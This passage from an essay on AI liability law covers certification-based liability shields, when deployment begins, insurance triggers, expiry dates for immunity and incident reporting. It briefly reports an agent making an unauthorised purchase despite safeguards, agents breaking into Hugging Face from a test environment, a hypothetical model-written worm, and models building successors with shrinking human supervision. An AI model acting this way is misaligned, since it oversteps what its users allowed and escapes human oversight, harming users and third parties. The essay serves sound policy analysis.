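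Other proposals would relieve developers of liability if they take safety measures. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two bills from 2025. A California bill would have let private organisations, chartered by the state's attorney general, audit and certify developers, who could use the certificate as a defence against injury claims. A federal bill, the RISE Act, would have protected developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals used their systems, provided that the developers published detailed information about the systems, though a doctor who relied on such a system would still have been liable to the patient.

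The strongest argument for such a bargain is that it addresses the problem Ramakrishnan identified. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason not to investigate its own product, and a liability shield would let it open its records to auditors. Ball also suggests protecting developers that follow good industry practice, while leaving others free to use different methods and bear the risk.

Haykel raises several objections. Certifiers need customers, so they may compete by being lenient. New capabilities can make an audit obsolete within weeks or months, and an attorney general may lack the knowledge to notice. The developers most in need of an audit can decline one. Even good auditors may not know what to look for. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguard against such purchases.

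These bills would also leave some victims with nothing, because a certificate that defeats an injury claim puts the loss on the victim even if the auditor made the mistake. The vaccine Act of 1986 also protected manufacturers, but it created a fund for the injured. A legislature could fix the problem in these bills by limiting the shield to punitive damages or by requiring certified developers to pay into a fund.

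### When does deployment begin?

All of these proposals depend on a deployment date, and frontier AI often has no clear one. A developer may use a new model internally to write code and speed up research, then give it to outside testers, then sell access to selected customers, and only later open it to the public. Anthropic gave one powerful model to a limited group, including organisations that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI has restricted some powerful cybersecurity capabilities to verified users. Staged release lets defenders repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

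Product liability applies only to products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially, so it misses several of these stages, as Ramakrishnan shows.

| How the model causes harm | Would product liability apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer uses it internally | No |
| A thief steals it from the developer | No |
| An outside safety tester misuses a copy | No |
| A selected customer pays for early access | Yes, if the model counts as a product |
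| A member of the public uses it through the developer's paid service | Yes, if the model counts as a product |
| Someone downloads weights that the developer has posted | Arguably, if the developer posted them for commercial advantage; otherwise almost certainly not |

Negligence can cover every row, although courts sometimes make exceptions when someone else commits the crime. This breadth is one of Ramakrishnan's best arguments for keeping negligence as the basic rule.

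The gap matters because companies may keep their strongest models for themselves. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers could use such systems internally for long periods, with each system helping to build the next under less and less human supervision. A company could also trade on financial markets with a model it never sold. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a developer's model writing a computer worm during a test and the worm spreading to millions of machines. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later also came from a testing environment.

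An insurance requirement that began at public release would not cover a company's internal use of a model before then. It could also encourage companies to delay release, since they could benefit from using the model internally without paying premiums. The requirement should begin earlier, perhaps when a model finishes training or first acts on outside systems. The EU's AI Act offers a possible trigger, since it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, so officials must be able to change it.

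Publishing a model's weights makes its deployment impossible to reverse. A developer can correct or withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A later liability rule may change who pays for the harm those copies cause, but it can no longer lead the developer to make them safer. Aircraft makers faced a similar problem with planes they had sold decades earlier.

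### Keeping the rules open to change

If a liability shield has an expiry date, the industry has to persuade the legislature to renew it, whereas victims would have to persuade the legislature to repeal a permanent one. The industry often succeeds, as it has with all five renewals of Price-Anderson, but Congress used some of them to demand more money for victims.

In the earlier numerical example, granting immunity at once was always slightly worse than waiting. Immunity with an expiry date could be better than waiting only if the date lowered K, the cost of imposing liability later, by more than 2. This is plausible if companies know from the start that the immunity will end, but much less plausible if they expect automatic renewal.

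The term must also be long enough for the shield's effects to appear, which took years with medical devices. But forty years, the latest term of Price-Anderson, would cover many generations of AI models. A term of about five years would give lawmakers evidence to consider while limiting the damage from a mistake.

Compulsory review works well for numbers that officials can change themselves, such as the airlines' compensation threshold, which ICAO adjusts. Reviews accomplish less when they only produce advice, as Britain's royal commission on injuries did in 1978.

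Both mechanisms depend on someone knowing what has gone wrong. California and New York now require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents. Reports can include near misses that would never lead to a lawsuit. Publishing the reports matters too. Galasso and Luo found that medical device makers faced fewer lawsuits when the FDA kept their problem reports out of public view. Companies have a reason to underreport, so Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer pay extra damages if it harms someone and has failed to disclose the incident or take reasonable steps to discover it.

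Requiring developers to keep records would help courts as well as legislatures. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their tests, the risks they accepted and their reasons. They note that voluntary safety standards can already serve as evidence of reasonable care in American courts, and that following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, for example, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats had one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save.

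Haykel would also shift the burden of proof. If a victim showed that an AI agent had departed from published safety methods, the developer would have to prove that it had taken proper care. A legislature could apply the same rule to missing records. A developer that could not produce its test results would have to prove that testing would not have revealed the danger, so keeping no records would no longer be the safer legal choice.
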